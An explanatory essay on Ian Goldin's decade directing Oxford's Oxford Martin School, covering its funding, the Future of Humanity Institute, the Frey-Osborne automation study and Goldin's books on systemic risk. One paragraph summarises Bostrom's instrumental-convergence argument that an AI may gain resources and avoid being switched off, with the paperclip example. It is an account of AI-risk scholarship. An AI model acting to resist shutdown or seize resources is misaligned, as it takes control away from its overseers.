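# Ian Goldin and the Oxford Martin School, 2006 to 2016

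## Who is Ian Goldin, and how did the Oxford Martin School work under Goldin's direction?

Ian Goldin is a South African-born development economist who became the first director of the Oxford Martin School in September 2006 and ran it for ten years. The School, part of the University of Oxford, funds interdisciplinary research on global problems such as pandemics, climate change, migration and financial crises. It also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and the researchers who produced a widely quoted estimate of how many American jobs machines could take over. Goldin has written about 25 books, several of them on the risks of globalisation.

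Goldin worked for three development banks before he directed the Oxford Martin School. He left apartheid South Africa to avoid arrest for his political activity, studied at the London School of Economics and Oxford, and worked for the OECD in Paris and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London. According to the Oxford Martin School's official biography, *Professor Ian Goldin*, he was chief executive of the Development Bank of Southern Africa from 1996 to 2001 and advised President Nelson Mandela. The University of Oxford's *Professor Ian Goldin* credits him with turning that bank from an apartheid institution into the leading provider of infrastructure finance in 14 countries. He joined the World Bank in 2001 as director of development policy and became a vice president in 2003. He resigned after Paul Wolfowitz replaced James Wolfensohn as the bank's president, and told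 the journalist Alison Boulton that he no longer expected to find his boss inspiring. He applied to Oxford in 2006.

### James Martin's gift

The School already existed by then. James Martin, a computer scientist and technology entrepreneur who had studied at Keble College, Oxford, gave $100 million in 2005 to set it up, originally as the James Martin 21st Century School. He later added $50 million, and Boulton describes the total as the largest gift Oxford has ever received. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, Martin worried that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think about big questions in context. He wanted specialists from different fields to work on the same problem and produce answers that people could use. Goldin (2016) recalls Martin's motto, "solutions, solutions, solutions", in *A new chapter for the Oxford Martin School*.

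The school was first designed as a hub with spokes. CORDIS reported in *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* that the hub would consist of a director, a small staff and about ten fellows. The spokes were ten research institutes, which began in 2005, the year before Goldin arrived. All but one had three years of funding and defined objectives. Martin's endowment would provide £3 million a year, a small sum for a central office and ten institutes.

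Goldin nevertheless remembers the School of 2006 as a "start-up" whose new director had to begin by finding a temporary office. The researchers worked in their own departments around Oxford, but the School did not yet have a centre. It got its permanent home, the renovated Old Indian Institute on Broad Street, only in October 2013.

### How a team got its money

The School organised its work into programmes, which were research teams that it funded for a fixed period. Each team had to be inside the University, and most drew on several departments. *Ideas into Action*, the School's 2015 report on its first ten years, lists four criteria that a proposal also had to meet. The research had to be of the highest academic quality, address a problem of global scale, promise real effects outside universities, and be impossible without the School.

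The last test is unusual. Any research council asks about quality and importance, but Goldin justified the School by arguing that councils struggled to pay for work that crossed disciplines. One team, for example, brought together 25 academics from five disciplines to study photosynthesis for clues to building quantum computers. The School used the same criteria again to judge how teams performed, according to its brochure *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, from about 2014.

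Goldin shared the job of choosing the winners. By 2015, at least, a seven-member management committee was responsible for strategy and for overseeing research funding. Its members were Goldin, the heads of Oxford's four academic divisions, one other divisional representative, and the pro-vice-chancellor for research.

The School paid a team's core costs and expected the team to raise more money elsewhere. It took this idea furthest with matched funding, which is money that a donor gives on condition that others contribute an agreed amount. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin offered $50 million on those terms. The environmental news site edie reported that each outside gift had to be at least $1 million and arrive before 12 March 2010. Newman (2010) reported in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, for Times Higher Education, that the University met the target in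 time with 30 donors, including the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft. Half of the $100 million that the School announced it had raised was Martin's own money.

More than 35 proposals competed for the matched funding, and 19 received it. According to Goldin's list in the James Martin 21st Century School's *Special Edition Summer Newsletter 2010* (2010), 15 of these were new programmes and four were projects within existing institutes, on emerging infections, stem cells, migration and ageing. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School* counts all 19 as new programmes, which slightly overstates the total. The round increased the School's programmes from 14 to 29, and the School took its present name that autumn.

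The match also excluded any team that could not find a donor with $1 million to spend, however well it did on the four tests. A team that had found a donor was in a slightly odd position, because it still had to argue that the work was impossible without the School. Goldin wrote that the 19 projects were those that best met the criteria, and there is no reason to doubt it, but he was choosing from a field that donors had already helped to shape.

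### The sums

The Oxford Martin School says on the finance page of its 2015 report that it raised and invested £50 million in research programmes between 2005 and 2015. That is a little over £1 million per team. The School says this money helped researchers obtain "a further £184m", and calls the result a leverage of 268%.

The printed figures are inconsistent, because an extra £184 million on top of £50 million would be 368%. They are consistent if £184 million is the total, which leaves £134 million from other funders. Goldin's introduction to the report also suggests this. He writes that outside contributions "more than tripled" the resources available, and £184 million is 3.7 times £50 million. The lower figure, £134 million, is safer to use.

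It is unclear how much of the £134 million the School can take credit for. Its best example is the Oxford Stem Cell Institute, a network of 43 laboratories that received about £400,000 from the School and went on to raise £60 million. Some of the School's money paid for small speculative experiments whose first results could then support larger applications. If the finance page includes the £60 million, one institute accounts for nearly half of all the outside money. But 43 Oxford laboratories in a fast-moving field would surely have won some large grants without the School's help.

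The School intended its funding to be temporary. The International Migration Institute, one of the original ten, grew into an independent research centre within the University. A plant science institute that began in 2010 had 14 other funders five years later. In 2010, Martin and Soros's Open Society Foundation funded a programme on economic modelling, which helped the School win a larger award from the Institute for New Economic Thinking in New York in 2012. The resulting Oxford institute had more than 70 affiliated scholars by 2015. Other programmes stopped, and the School's funding for a World Education Institute and a climate policy group ran out in 2008.

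From 2015 the School chose one theme a year for its competitions and expected to fund up to three projects each time, for up to five years. The first theme was the management of shared global resources such as the oceans, and the School funded four projects.

### From grant to vaccine

The Institute for Vaccine Design, led by the geneticist Adrian Hill and the biologist Susan Lea, was one of the 15 new programmes of 2010. Oxford already had strong vaccine groups, and the grant was meant to connect them so that researchers could move between the genetics of a pathogen, the immune response to it, clinical trials and the economics of who gets the vaccine. The first targets were pandemic influenza, malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and meningitis, and the team later added hepatitis. The School renamed the institute the Oxford Martin Programme on Vaccines, and its grant ended in September 2015, according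 to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Vaccines*.

That same month Britain added Bexsero, a vaccine against meningitis B, to its childhood immunisation scheme. Members of the programme had been part of the collaboration that developed it. They had also found a way to keep a key component of meningococcal vaccines stable for months instead of days, and the drug company Novartis took up that work.

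The most far-reaching result came after the funding had ended. While working on influenza, the team helped to develop ChAdOx1, a viral vector, meaning a modified, harmless virus that carries genetic material from a pathogen into the body so that the immune system learns to recognise the pathogen. ChAdOx1 later became the basis of the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. This is the School's own account, in *How Oxford's vaccine research is saving millions of lives worldwide* (2026), but it is fairly careful, since the School calls itself an early supporter of the groups involved and writes that the team "helped". The five-year grant paid for only a small part of developing a licensed vaccine, but it was an early part, when nobody could know that a vector for influenza would matter in a coronavirus pandemic.

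### Whose 45 programmes?

Summaries of Goldin's decade usually give 45 programmes, 500 academics and 100 disciplines. All three numbers are the School's own counts. The 2015 report uses them for the ten years from 2005, while the School's later biography of Goldin uses them for what the School did "during his decade as Director". The University's page says Goldin personally "started" all 45 programmes, with more than 400 academics.

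The dates do not support that claim. The Oxford Martin School's 2015 report lists 44 programmes with the years in which their funding began. One programme is missing from the list, possibly economic modelling, which had by then become part of the larger economics institute. Ten programmes began in 2005, before Goldin became director, and none began in 2006 or 2007. Nine followed in 2008 and 2009, twelve in 2010 with the matched money, and thirteen more by 2015. About 34 programmes therefore started under Goldin, roughly three-quarters of the total. He also oversaw the expansion of some programmes and the closure of others.

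The other two numbers are less firm. The School's list of academics includes people who never received money from it or its partners. Boulton, writing in about 2014, counted over 300 researchers in 20 disciplines. Having 300 people at one time is consistent with having 500 over a decade. The totals of 20 and 100 disciplines differ because they use the word "discipline" differently. The School's diagram of its disciplines, for example, counts atomic, particle and theoretical physics separately. The same diagram shows fewer than 40 university departments, which is probably a better guide to the School's breadth.

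There are few independent assessments of the research as a whole. Newman's article confirms only the fund-raising, and Boulton's profile is friendly. The School's main venture into politics has received a more thorough outside review.

### The Commission for Future Generations

Goldin initiated the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, which the School set up in September 2012. Pascal Lamy, who was nearing the end of his term as head of the World Trade Organization, chaired it, and Goldin was vice-chair. The 19 members included the economists Amartya Sen and Nicholas Stern, the astronomer Martin Rees, the Chilean politician Michelle Bachelet and the Chinese official Liu He. The commission published its report, *Now for the Long Term*, in October 2013.

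The commissioners concluded that politicians rarely plan beyond the next election and companies rarely plan beyond the next financial report, so negotiations on climate, trade and security stall while the problems grow. The executive summary also lists other obstacles, including institutions that have failed to adapt, falling public trust, problems that escalate faster than anyone can solve them, and cultural differences. The commissioners also studied cases in which countries had broken a deadlock, such as the protection of the ozone layer and the campaigns against smoking.

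They made 15 proposals. Several were for new organisations or networks:

- Worldstat, to improve the quality and availability of the world's statistics
- CyberEx, an early-warning platform for threats to computer security
- a "C20-C30-C40" coalition of countries, companies and cities to act on climate change without waiting for a treaty
- Fit Cities, a network of cities against non-communicable diseases

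Other proposals would have changed the rules. International bodies would have had sunset clauses, so that they regularly had to justify their existence, and governments would have redirected harmful fossil fuel and farming subsidies to the poor. The commissioners also objected to how economists might apply discounting, the practice of counting a benefit as worth less the later it comes. They opposed giving people's interests less weight merely because those people are not yet born.

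In November 2013, Stewart Patrick reviewed the report in *Looking Past the Inbox* for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Patrick thought it far better than most reports by eminent persons, and full of new ideas, but politically unrealistic. In his view, its proposals required elected leaders to put long-term global interests ahead of what their voters want now, and it offered little on how to change the incentives that stop them. He asked how anyone would persuade India's parliament to abolish subsidies on which peasant communities depend. He also found no mention of sovereignty, and thought the commissioners believed that governments disagree mainly because they lack knowledge. That last criticism is a little unfair, since the commissioners named vested interests and electoral cycles as obstacles, but the one about incentives is harder to answer.

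Later events mostly support Patrick's view. According to the Oxford Martin School's progress report one year on, *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014), the School was pursuing four of the 15 proposals. A working group was drafting a plan for Worldstat. A network of cities and a network of businesses liked the idea of the climate coalition and were discussing a scoping exercise, while the School was still approaching countries. The School and the OECD were working out what an index of long-term government might measure. Talks on Fit Cities had begun with the London mayor's office. None of the four was operating yet. All of them could start with a meeting, and none required a government to give up a subsidy.

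The School also stressed that people in 171 countries had viewed the report online more than a million times (some accounts report these views as downloads). The figure shows interest in the report but doesn't measure its effect on policy. A different part of the School, a programme on human rights for future generations, came closest to producing a legal result. It was one of the partners in a Welsh Government project that led to the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions.

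### The handover in 2016

In February 2016 the University named Achim Steiner, head of the United Nations Environment Programme since 2006, as the School's next director. The vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, chaired the selection panel, and its three outside advisers, Rees, Stern and the conservationist Julia Marton-Lefèvre, had all sat on Goldin's commission (Oxford Martin School, 2016). Steiner took over on 1 September. The School has kept growing since, and by October 2025 it had supported more than 100 programmes (Oxford Martin School, *20 Years of Impact*, 2025).

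Goldin stayed in Oxford as Professor of Globalisation and Development and later led three of the School's programmes, on technological and economic change, the future of work and the future of development. He wrote in his farewell article that, as an economist, he had never before seen progress in science and medicine at first hand, and that ten years among the School's researchers had changed how he understood technological change.

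## What did the School do for research on AI and existential risk?

The School paid for much of the early academic work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The definition includes disasters that people survive but never recover from. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be existential if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

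Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, did more than anyone to make existential risk a subject of research. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he argued that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. For example, if ten trillion people could live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten million lives on average.

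The sum only works if future lives count as much as present ones, a principle close to the one behind the Goldin commission's objection to discounting. It also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this second problem in a 2010 paper that discussed whether particle accelerators could destroy the planet. If physicists put the chance at one in a billion, their theory or arithmetic is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, so their figure is a poor guide to the real risk.

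### Who founded the Future of Humanity Institute?

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and James Martin's gift paid for it. Goldin cannot have founded it, though some accounts credit him, because FHI counted its output from November 2005, ten months before he took office. FHI's first web page already named Bostrom as director.

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow when he heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund research on the future. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom made his case to the University's development office. FHI staff liked to tell a story that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors, but Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) that Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

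The grant was small. It covered a few people for three years, and early on FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg, one of the first of them, recalls in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the team sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Its first major project, with European Union money, was about the ethics of improving human abilities. The researchers still worked on global risks, and in 2008 they held a conference on the subject, which Martin attended.

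### What FHI got from the School under Goldin

The School gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The first grant was for three years, so the extensions came under Goldin. Extensions were not automatic, since the School let its funding for two other groups run out in 2008. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* correctly gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, but Bostrom's group had already won a second School grant, for a programme on future technology, which brought in another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014.

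Sandberg estimates that the School provided 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016, and that the insurer Amlin and private donors provided about 20% each. This breakdown seems to leave out research grants such as the European one, so the School's share was probably lower. The School was still FHI's main supporter for most of Goldin's decade.

The School also put FHI in regular contact with its other teams, most of which had narrower subjects. FHI's job was to look for long-term problems that cut across those subjects. The contact helped with a question from Amlin, which had asked FHI whether insurers were creating a systemic risk by all relying on the same few catastrophe models, since one error could then hurt the whole industry. FHI helped produce a scoring system in 2015, but the subject never fit FHI's research well, and the work later moved to a collaboration with the School's economics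 institute.

Goldin's own influence is clearest in Sandberg's recollection that teams had to do good research and also answer "so what?" by explaining how their work could change the world. If they had an answer, the School would help them take their work to policymakers abroad. Sandberg thinks this helped to keep FHI ambitious. He is an insider and admits that his history is not unbiased, but he wrote it almost eight years after Goldin stepped down and had little reason to flatter him.

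### The turn to AI

FHI's first web page mentioned artificial intelligence only as one of several radical technologies. Its researchers worried about AI from the start, but AI was not yet a core part of their academic work. That changed by accident after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest.

In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first devoted to AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke, and attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. FHI then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

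The book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Its argument about risk depends on two claims that Bostrom had already made in a 2012 paper. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI given the task of making paperclips ends up converting the Earth into paperclip factories. The AI isn't hostile to people, but nothing in its goal protects them.

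The argument assumes a machine that pursues goals of its own across many situations. Eric Drexler, an engineer who joined FHI in 2011, questioned this assumption in 2019 while still there. He argued that companies could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised AI services, few of which would need to act like an agent with goals. Drexler's objection does not contradict Bostrom's two claims, but it implies that the danger depends on what developers choose to build.

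*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Musk later gave $10 million for research on AI risk. In 2015 FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, the American charity that distributed Musk's money.

### The Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology

The School counts the book as a result of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a team created with the School's second grant to Bostrom's group. Bostrom directed the programme from 2011 to 2014, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The programme was closely tied to FHI, and several people worked for both.

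The programme's researchers tried to look thirty to fifty years ahead. They studied machine superintelligence in detail and surveyed other technologies more broadly, including synthetic biology and surveillance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. On the same page, the School calls the programme the leader of its academic field. The School was judging a programme it had funded, although the programme had few competitors at other universities in 2014.

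The programme's most quoted result concerned a much nearer future and came from a study of which American jobs computers could do. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist in the programme, prepared the study with Maike Osborne, a machine-learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department who published at the time as Michael Osborne. They drew on a workshop about machines and employment that the programme and the department hosted. Bostrom, Sandberg and several of their colleagues commented on the work. The Goldin whom Frey and Osborne thank is Claudia Goldin, the Harvard economist.

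### How Frey and Osborne got to 47%

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. They matched it to employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, or about 97% of US employment in 2010.

They then labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if the group thought existing technology, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt confident about.

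Next they needed a way to extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations. Frey and Osborne believed that machines still struggled with three kinds of work, and they picked nine O*NET variables to measure how much of it each job required:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
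- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

Most of these variables measure the level of skill a job needs. Screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly takes a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery takes a high level.

The authors fed the nine scores and the 70 labels into a Gaussian process classifier. This is a statistical method that gives each occupation a hidden score, *f*, on the assumption that occupations with similar characteristics have similar scores. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

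P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores bring it closer to 100%. If an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, its probability moves towards 50%. The method doesn't assume a straight-line relationship, so it can allow for a skill that matters only when a job also requires another skill.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simpler linear model scored 0.827.

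They then trained it on all 70 labels and calculated the probability of automation for every occupation, including those they had labelled themselves. Some of the results didn't fit their labels. Surveyors, whom they had labelled automatable, had a probability of 38%, slightly lower than the 40% for judges, whom they had labelled safe.

The last step was to sort the occupations into groups, with those above a 70% probability labelled "high risk" and those below 30% "low risk". The high-risk group contained 47% of US employment, the medium group 19% and the low-risk group 33%. Most transport, office support and factory jobs were in the high-risk group, as were cashiers and telemarketers. Jobs with low pay and low educational requirements tended to have the highest probabilities.

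### What the 47% does not mean

Frey and Osborne estimated that technology might be able to do 47% of American jobs after an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". That also depends on wages, the price of equipment, the law and public resistance. They left out these factors, as well as any new jobs that the technology might create.

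The 47% also depends on the threshold, because an occupation at 71% adds all its workers to the total, while one at 69% adds none.

The score of 0.894 shows that the researchers' labels fit a consistent pattern in the nine variables. It does not measure the accuracy of the forecasts, because nobody in 2013 could check the labels against later events. If the researchers were consistently wrong about what machines could do, the classifier would reproduce their mistake and still score well.

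Sandberg fairly calls the 47% figure "widely cited (and misunderstood)", but the wording of "The Future of Employment" is partly to blame for readers taking it as a forecast. The paper described the jobs as "at risk" and said that workers in several large sectors were likely to lose out to computers. It also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, although a job that is very likely to be automatable won't necessarily be automated soon.

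### Later estimates

Other economists mainly objected that Frey and Osborne had classified whole occupations, whereas machines take over tasks, and people with the same job title may do different tasks. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made this case in a 2016 paper for the OECD, using a survey that asked individual workers what they did. Many workers in supposedly high-risk occupations did things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. Using the same 70% threshold as Frey and Osborne, they put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. A 2018 OECD paper by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put the figure at 14% across 32 countries.

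These estimates are better for judging how many jobs might disappear entirely. They are less independent of the 2013 study than they look, because both teams relied on Frey and Osborne's assessments of which occupations were automatable. Using data on individual workers accounts for differences within an occupation, but doesn't correct any errors in those assessments about what machines can do.

That view began to look dated when chatbots improved. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had treated social interaction as difficult for computers even when it was entirely in text. Ten years later, they reassessed their argument in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They concluded that generative AI, which produces text and images, had let machines do a wider range of work, and that remote jobs were now more exposed than jobs that depend on meeting people. They also expected it to help less skilled workers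 do jobs that once required more skill, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*. For writers and artists, the likely result was more competition and lower pay.

They remained doubtful about full automation. They thought firms would keep people involved because AI systems made things up, and would avoid using AI where mistakes had serious consequences. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because nobody can specify in advance what a truly new work should be like.

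This last claim has held up poorly. By 2026 AI systems were proving mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. The 2013 study had put the probability of automation at under 5% for mathematicians and at 4% for developers of software applications. Oddly, Frey and Osborne had written in the same paper that algorithms would probably write programs better than people do eventually. Their classifier could not account for this because it used only the nine variables and treated originality as a protection against automation.

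The effect on employment is harder to see. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the whole American labour market in October 2025. Both can be true if firms first respond by hiring fewer beginners. Neither result shows how many jobs will be lost, but the pattern differs from that in the 2013 study, where office clerks and drivers were in danger and programmers with degrees were mostly safe.

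### Who deserves the credit?

Bostrom deserves most of the credit for the existential risk and AI research. He proposed the institute, hired its staff and wrote the book that turned it towards AI. Martin's part was nearly as important at the beginning, because FHI had no track record and no clear academic discipline, and ordinary funders avoid such projects. He also argued for the institute when he visited Oxford. Frey and Osborne deserve both the credit and the criticism for the jobs study.

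Goldin's contribution was to keep the work going. Under his direction, the School extended FHI's first grant and then paid for the programme that produced the jobs study, at a time when AI risk was an eccentric subject. Without the extension, the three-year project could easily have ended in 2008 or 2009. But Goldin shared funding decisions with others, and there is no sign that he steered the researchers towards AI.

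FHI became large through later donations. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than five times what the School had given to FHI and the technology programme combined. But FHI already had a reputation and a bestselling book by then, and the School had helped fund the work behind them.

### The end of FHI

FHI grew to about 40 staff. It was administratively part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the two got on badly. FHI wanted to hire quickly and from many fields, while the faculty had slower procedures and valued different kinds of work. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy but concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, four years after Goldin left the School's directorship, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining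 contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its AI governance team had left the University in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

The School has since returned to the subject with its own AI Governance Initiative, which combines technical research on AI with policy analysis.

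## What do The Butterfly Defect and Age of Discovery argue, and do the arguments hold?

Goldin wrote both books with colleagues at the School while he was its director. Both start from the worry that the connections that have made people richer and healthier also spread harm. *The Butterfly Defect* (2014) treats this as a problem of economics and government. Goldin wrote it with Mike Mariathasan, who teaches finance and worked on the book at the School's economics institute. *Age of Discovery* (2016) compares the present with the Renaissance. Goldin wrote it with Chris Kutarna, a consultant and fellow of the School.

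### From efficiency to fragility

Goldin and Mariathasan begin by crediting the spread of the internet and the opening of borders since the fall of the Berlin Wall with longer lives and a large fall in poverty. They want integration to continue. In a review that Dawn reprinted in July 2014, the Financial Times's world trade editor called The Butterfly Defect a "rare beast" because it both defends globalisation and warns about it.

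The second step is that efficiency concentrates activity. Companies all look for low taxes, low wages and light regulation, so they end up in the same places. Alice Friedemann's notes on *The Butterfly Defect* record that Thailand made 40% of the world's hard disk drives, and that the share of the three largest American banks rose from 10% in 1990 to 40% in 2008. Companies also cut stocks and spare capacity. They buy from suppliers who have suppliers of their own, so a manufacturer may depend on a factory it has never heard of.

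A failure at one of these crowded points can harm people far away. No company has much reason to prevent this, because most of the damage falls on others. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. If a flood stops car production on another continent, the blame could lie with the carmaker, its supplier or the local government that allowed building on a flood plain.

The last step in the argument is that governments mostly act within their own borders and change more slowly than technology does. To support this, Goldin and Mariathasan (2014) compare finance with other global networks in *To preserve the benefits from globalization, global connectivity requires global coordination*. Finance had well-funded national and international supervisors and enormous amounts of data, but the supervisors still failed to prevent the 2008 crisis. The bodies responsible for other global networks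 are weaker, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### What makes a risk systemic?

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and damages the whole. An earthquake that flattens a city remains a local loss if banks, factories and hospitals elsewhere keep working. A much smaller failure can spread further, as it did in the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States. In the book's account, as retold by Verkhivker (2015) in *Book Review*, a bug in an alarm system in Ohio kept workers from noticing overloaded power lines, the failures spread as far as New York, and the damage came to between $6 billion and $10 billion.

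Goldin sometimes defines systemic risk more loosely. In an August 2014 interview in Prospect, *The promise and the perils of globalisation*, he defined systemic risks as those that spill over borders between countries or sectors. This is too broad, because it would include smoke drifting from one country into another even though no system has failed. The looser meaning may explain why the book has a chapter on inequality, which an economics blogger, in *Book Review* (2018), found a little forced.

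### Banks, floods and flights

The finance chapter, which Goldin and Mariathasan wrote with Co-Pierre Georg and Tiffany Vogel, has the most detailed case. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages and sold claims on the repayments. A bank with $100 of loans had to hold $8 of capital against losses, but if it turned the loans into a security it needed much less, or none. Banks moved many of these assets to separate legal entities in places like the Cayman Islands, beyond the reach of regulators. They also guaranteed those entities' debts, so they still bore the risk even though it no longer appeared in their accounts.

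When American borrowers defaulted, nobody knew which banks would have to pay. A bank's safety depended on the banks that owed it money, whose safety depended on the banks that owed them money, and so on. Even healthy banks became afraid to trade. According to the book, losses had reached $4.1 trillion by 2009.

In the supply-chain case, the 2011 floods in Thailand caused a shortage that spread to car and computer makers around the world because so many of them had chosen the same cheap location. Too many connections can't have been the whole problem, since a computer maker with a second source of disk drives in another country would have had one more connection and been less exposed to the flood. Goldin and Mariathasan accept this when they recommend spreading production out, but their general statements that connectivity brings risk tend to obscure it.

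For pandemics, they use a simulation by the physicists Dirk Brockmann, Lars Hufnagel and Theo Geisel, who used data on 95% of the world's civil air traffic to model the spread of a disease as infectious as SARS. If an infected person had made two flights, stopping a global pandemic would on average have required vaccinating 75% of the world's population, and after three flights, everyone. These figures concern vaccination alone. Health authorities ended the SARS outbreak in 2003 without any vaccine, by finding and isolating patients.

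### An illustration with ten banks

An invented example helps distinguish protective connections from harmful ones. Suppose there are ten banks, each able to absorb a loss of 5. One fails, and the banks that lent to it share its losses equally. If *k* banks share a total loss of *L*, each loses *L*/*k* and survives as long as *L*/*k* is no more than 5.

| Total loss | Banks sharing it | Loss for each | Further failures |
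|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 60 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 60 | 9 | 6.7 | 9 |

If the loss is 20, sharing it widely protects the banks. Two banks cannot absorb it, but four or more can. If the loss is 60, each additional bank that shares it also fails. The nine survivors can absorb 45 between them, so sharing a loss among all nine protects them up to that figure and makes them all fail above it. Goldin and Mariathasan take a similar idea from Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who called connectivity a "knife-edge" property, meaning that links between banks insure them up to a point and then amplify the shock.

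The table makes isolation look better than it is, however, because it leaves out any damage beyond the two banks that take a loss of 60 and fail. Those two can absorb only 10 of that loss. If the other 50 passes to the remaining seven banks, each loses 7.1 and they all fail too. The seven survive only if someone outside the group, such as a government, bears the 50.

Larger reserves would also help. If every bank could absorb a loss of 7 instead of 5, all nine would survive a total loss of 60. But the ten banks would have to keep another 20 in reserve between them for a crisis that might never come.

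### Who would pay for resilience?

Goldin and Mariathasan offer six principles. Governments and companies should build resilience and avoid relying on a single channel or place, explain risks and choices openly, measure risk better, correct incentives that reward people for creating it, set aside money and expertise for emergencies, and hold firms everywhere to the same legal standards.

Verkhivker admired the book but complained that these remedies were generalities, with no worked examples of how to fix a particular network. That is a fair criticism of the list, but Goldin was more specific in the Prospect interview. He proposed using competition policy to stop any one bank, port or airport from becoming too big to fail, and said this might change how people think about expanding Heathrow. He also wanted the problem to determine who joins an agreement. A deal on tax avoidance needs the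 Cayman Islands and Luxembourg, while one on credit derivatives needs New York, London and Frankfurt. He warned against fighting complexity with complexity, citing the roughly 33,000 pages of rules under America's Dodd-Frank Act.

The economics blogger's objection is harder to meet. The blogger thought Goldin and Mariathasan had blamed managers and policymakers while ignoring the customers, shareholders and voters who reward them for short-term thinking. A company that pays for spare capacity must charge its customers more or pay its shareholders less, and a rival that doesn't will undercut it. Politicians who repair old infrastructure have to raise taxes. The book's best answer is its principle on incentives, together with common legal standards. A rule that makes every bank hold reserves of 7 removes the advantage of holding 5. But somebody still has to vote for the rule, and the book is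 weaker on that, as was the Commission for Future Generations.

The Financial Times reviewer wondered whether globalisation might already be resilient, since it had survived every disaster the book describes. But governments rescued the banks in 2008 at great expense, and Goldin (2020) pointed out in *Contagion* that rich countries had used up much of their capacity to respond by the time the next shock arrived.

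### Did Goldin predict Covid-19?

That shock was a pandemic. Goldin (2020) wrote in *COVID-19*, in May of that year, that in the 2014 book he had "predicted that a pandemic would lead to the next financial crisis", and a worse one than in 2008. His public statements in 2014 were more cautious. He and Mariathasan listed a contagious virus spreading through transport networks, environmental hazards and a collapse of computer networks among several shocks that could do more damage than the financial crisis. Goldin told Prospect that a pandemic "can lead to a financial crisis".

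These were good warnings but not forecasts, which would have needed a date, a probability, or at least a reason to expect a pandemic before the other disasters on the list. Goldin had told Prospect that he was describing uncertainty, meaning events to which nobody can assign a probability. It is hard to hold that view and also claim to have predicted which disaster would come next.

The financial half of the claim doesn't fit well either. The recession of 2020 was deeper than that of 2009, but governments and central banks intervened quickly and there was no chain of bank failures as in 2008. In March 2020 Goldin worried that a pandemic might close Wall Street or Canary Wharf and make the damage worse, because so many financial firms had their headquarters side by side. But digital networks, which he counted among the sources of risk, had made the crowded offices less important. Within weeks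 most of the firms' staff were working from home, and the markets stayed open.

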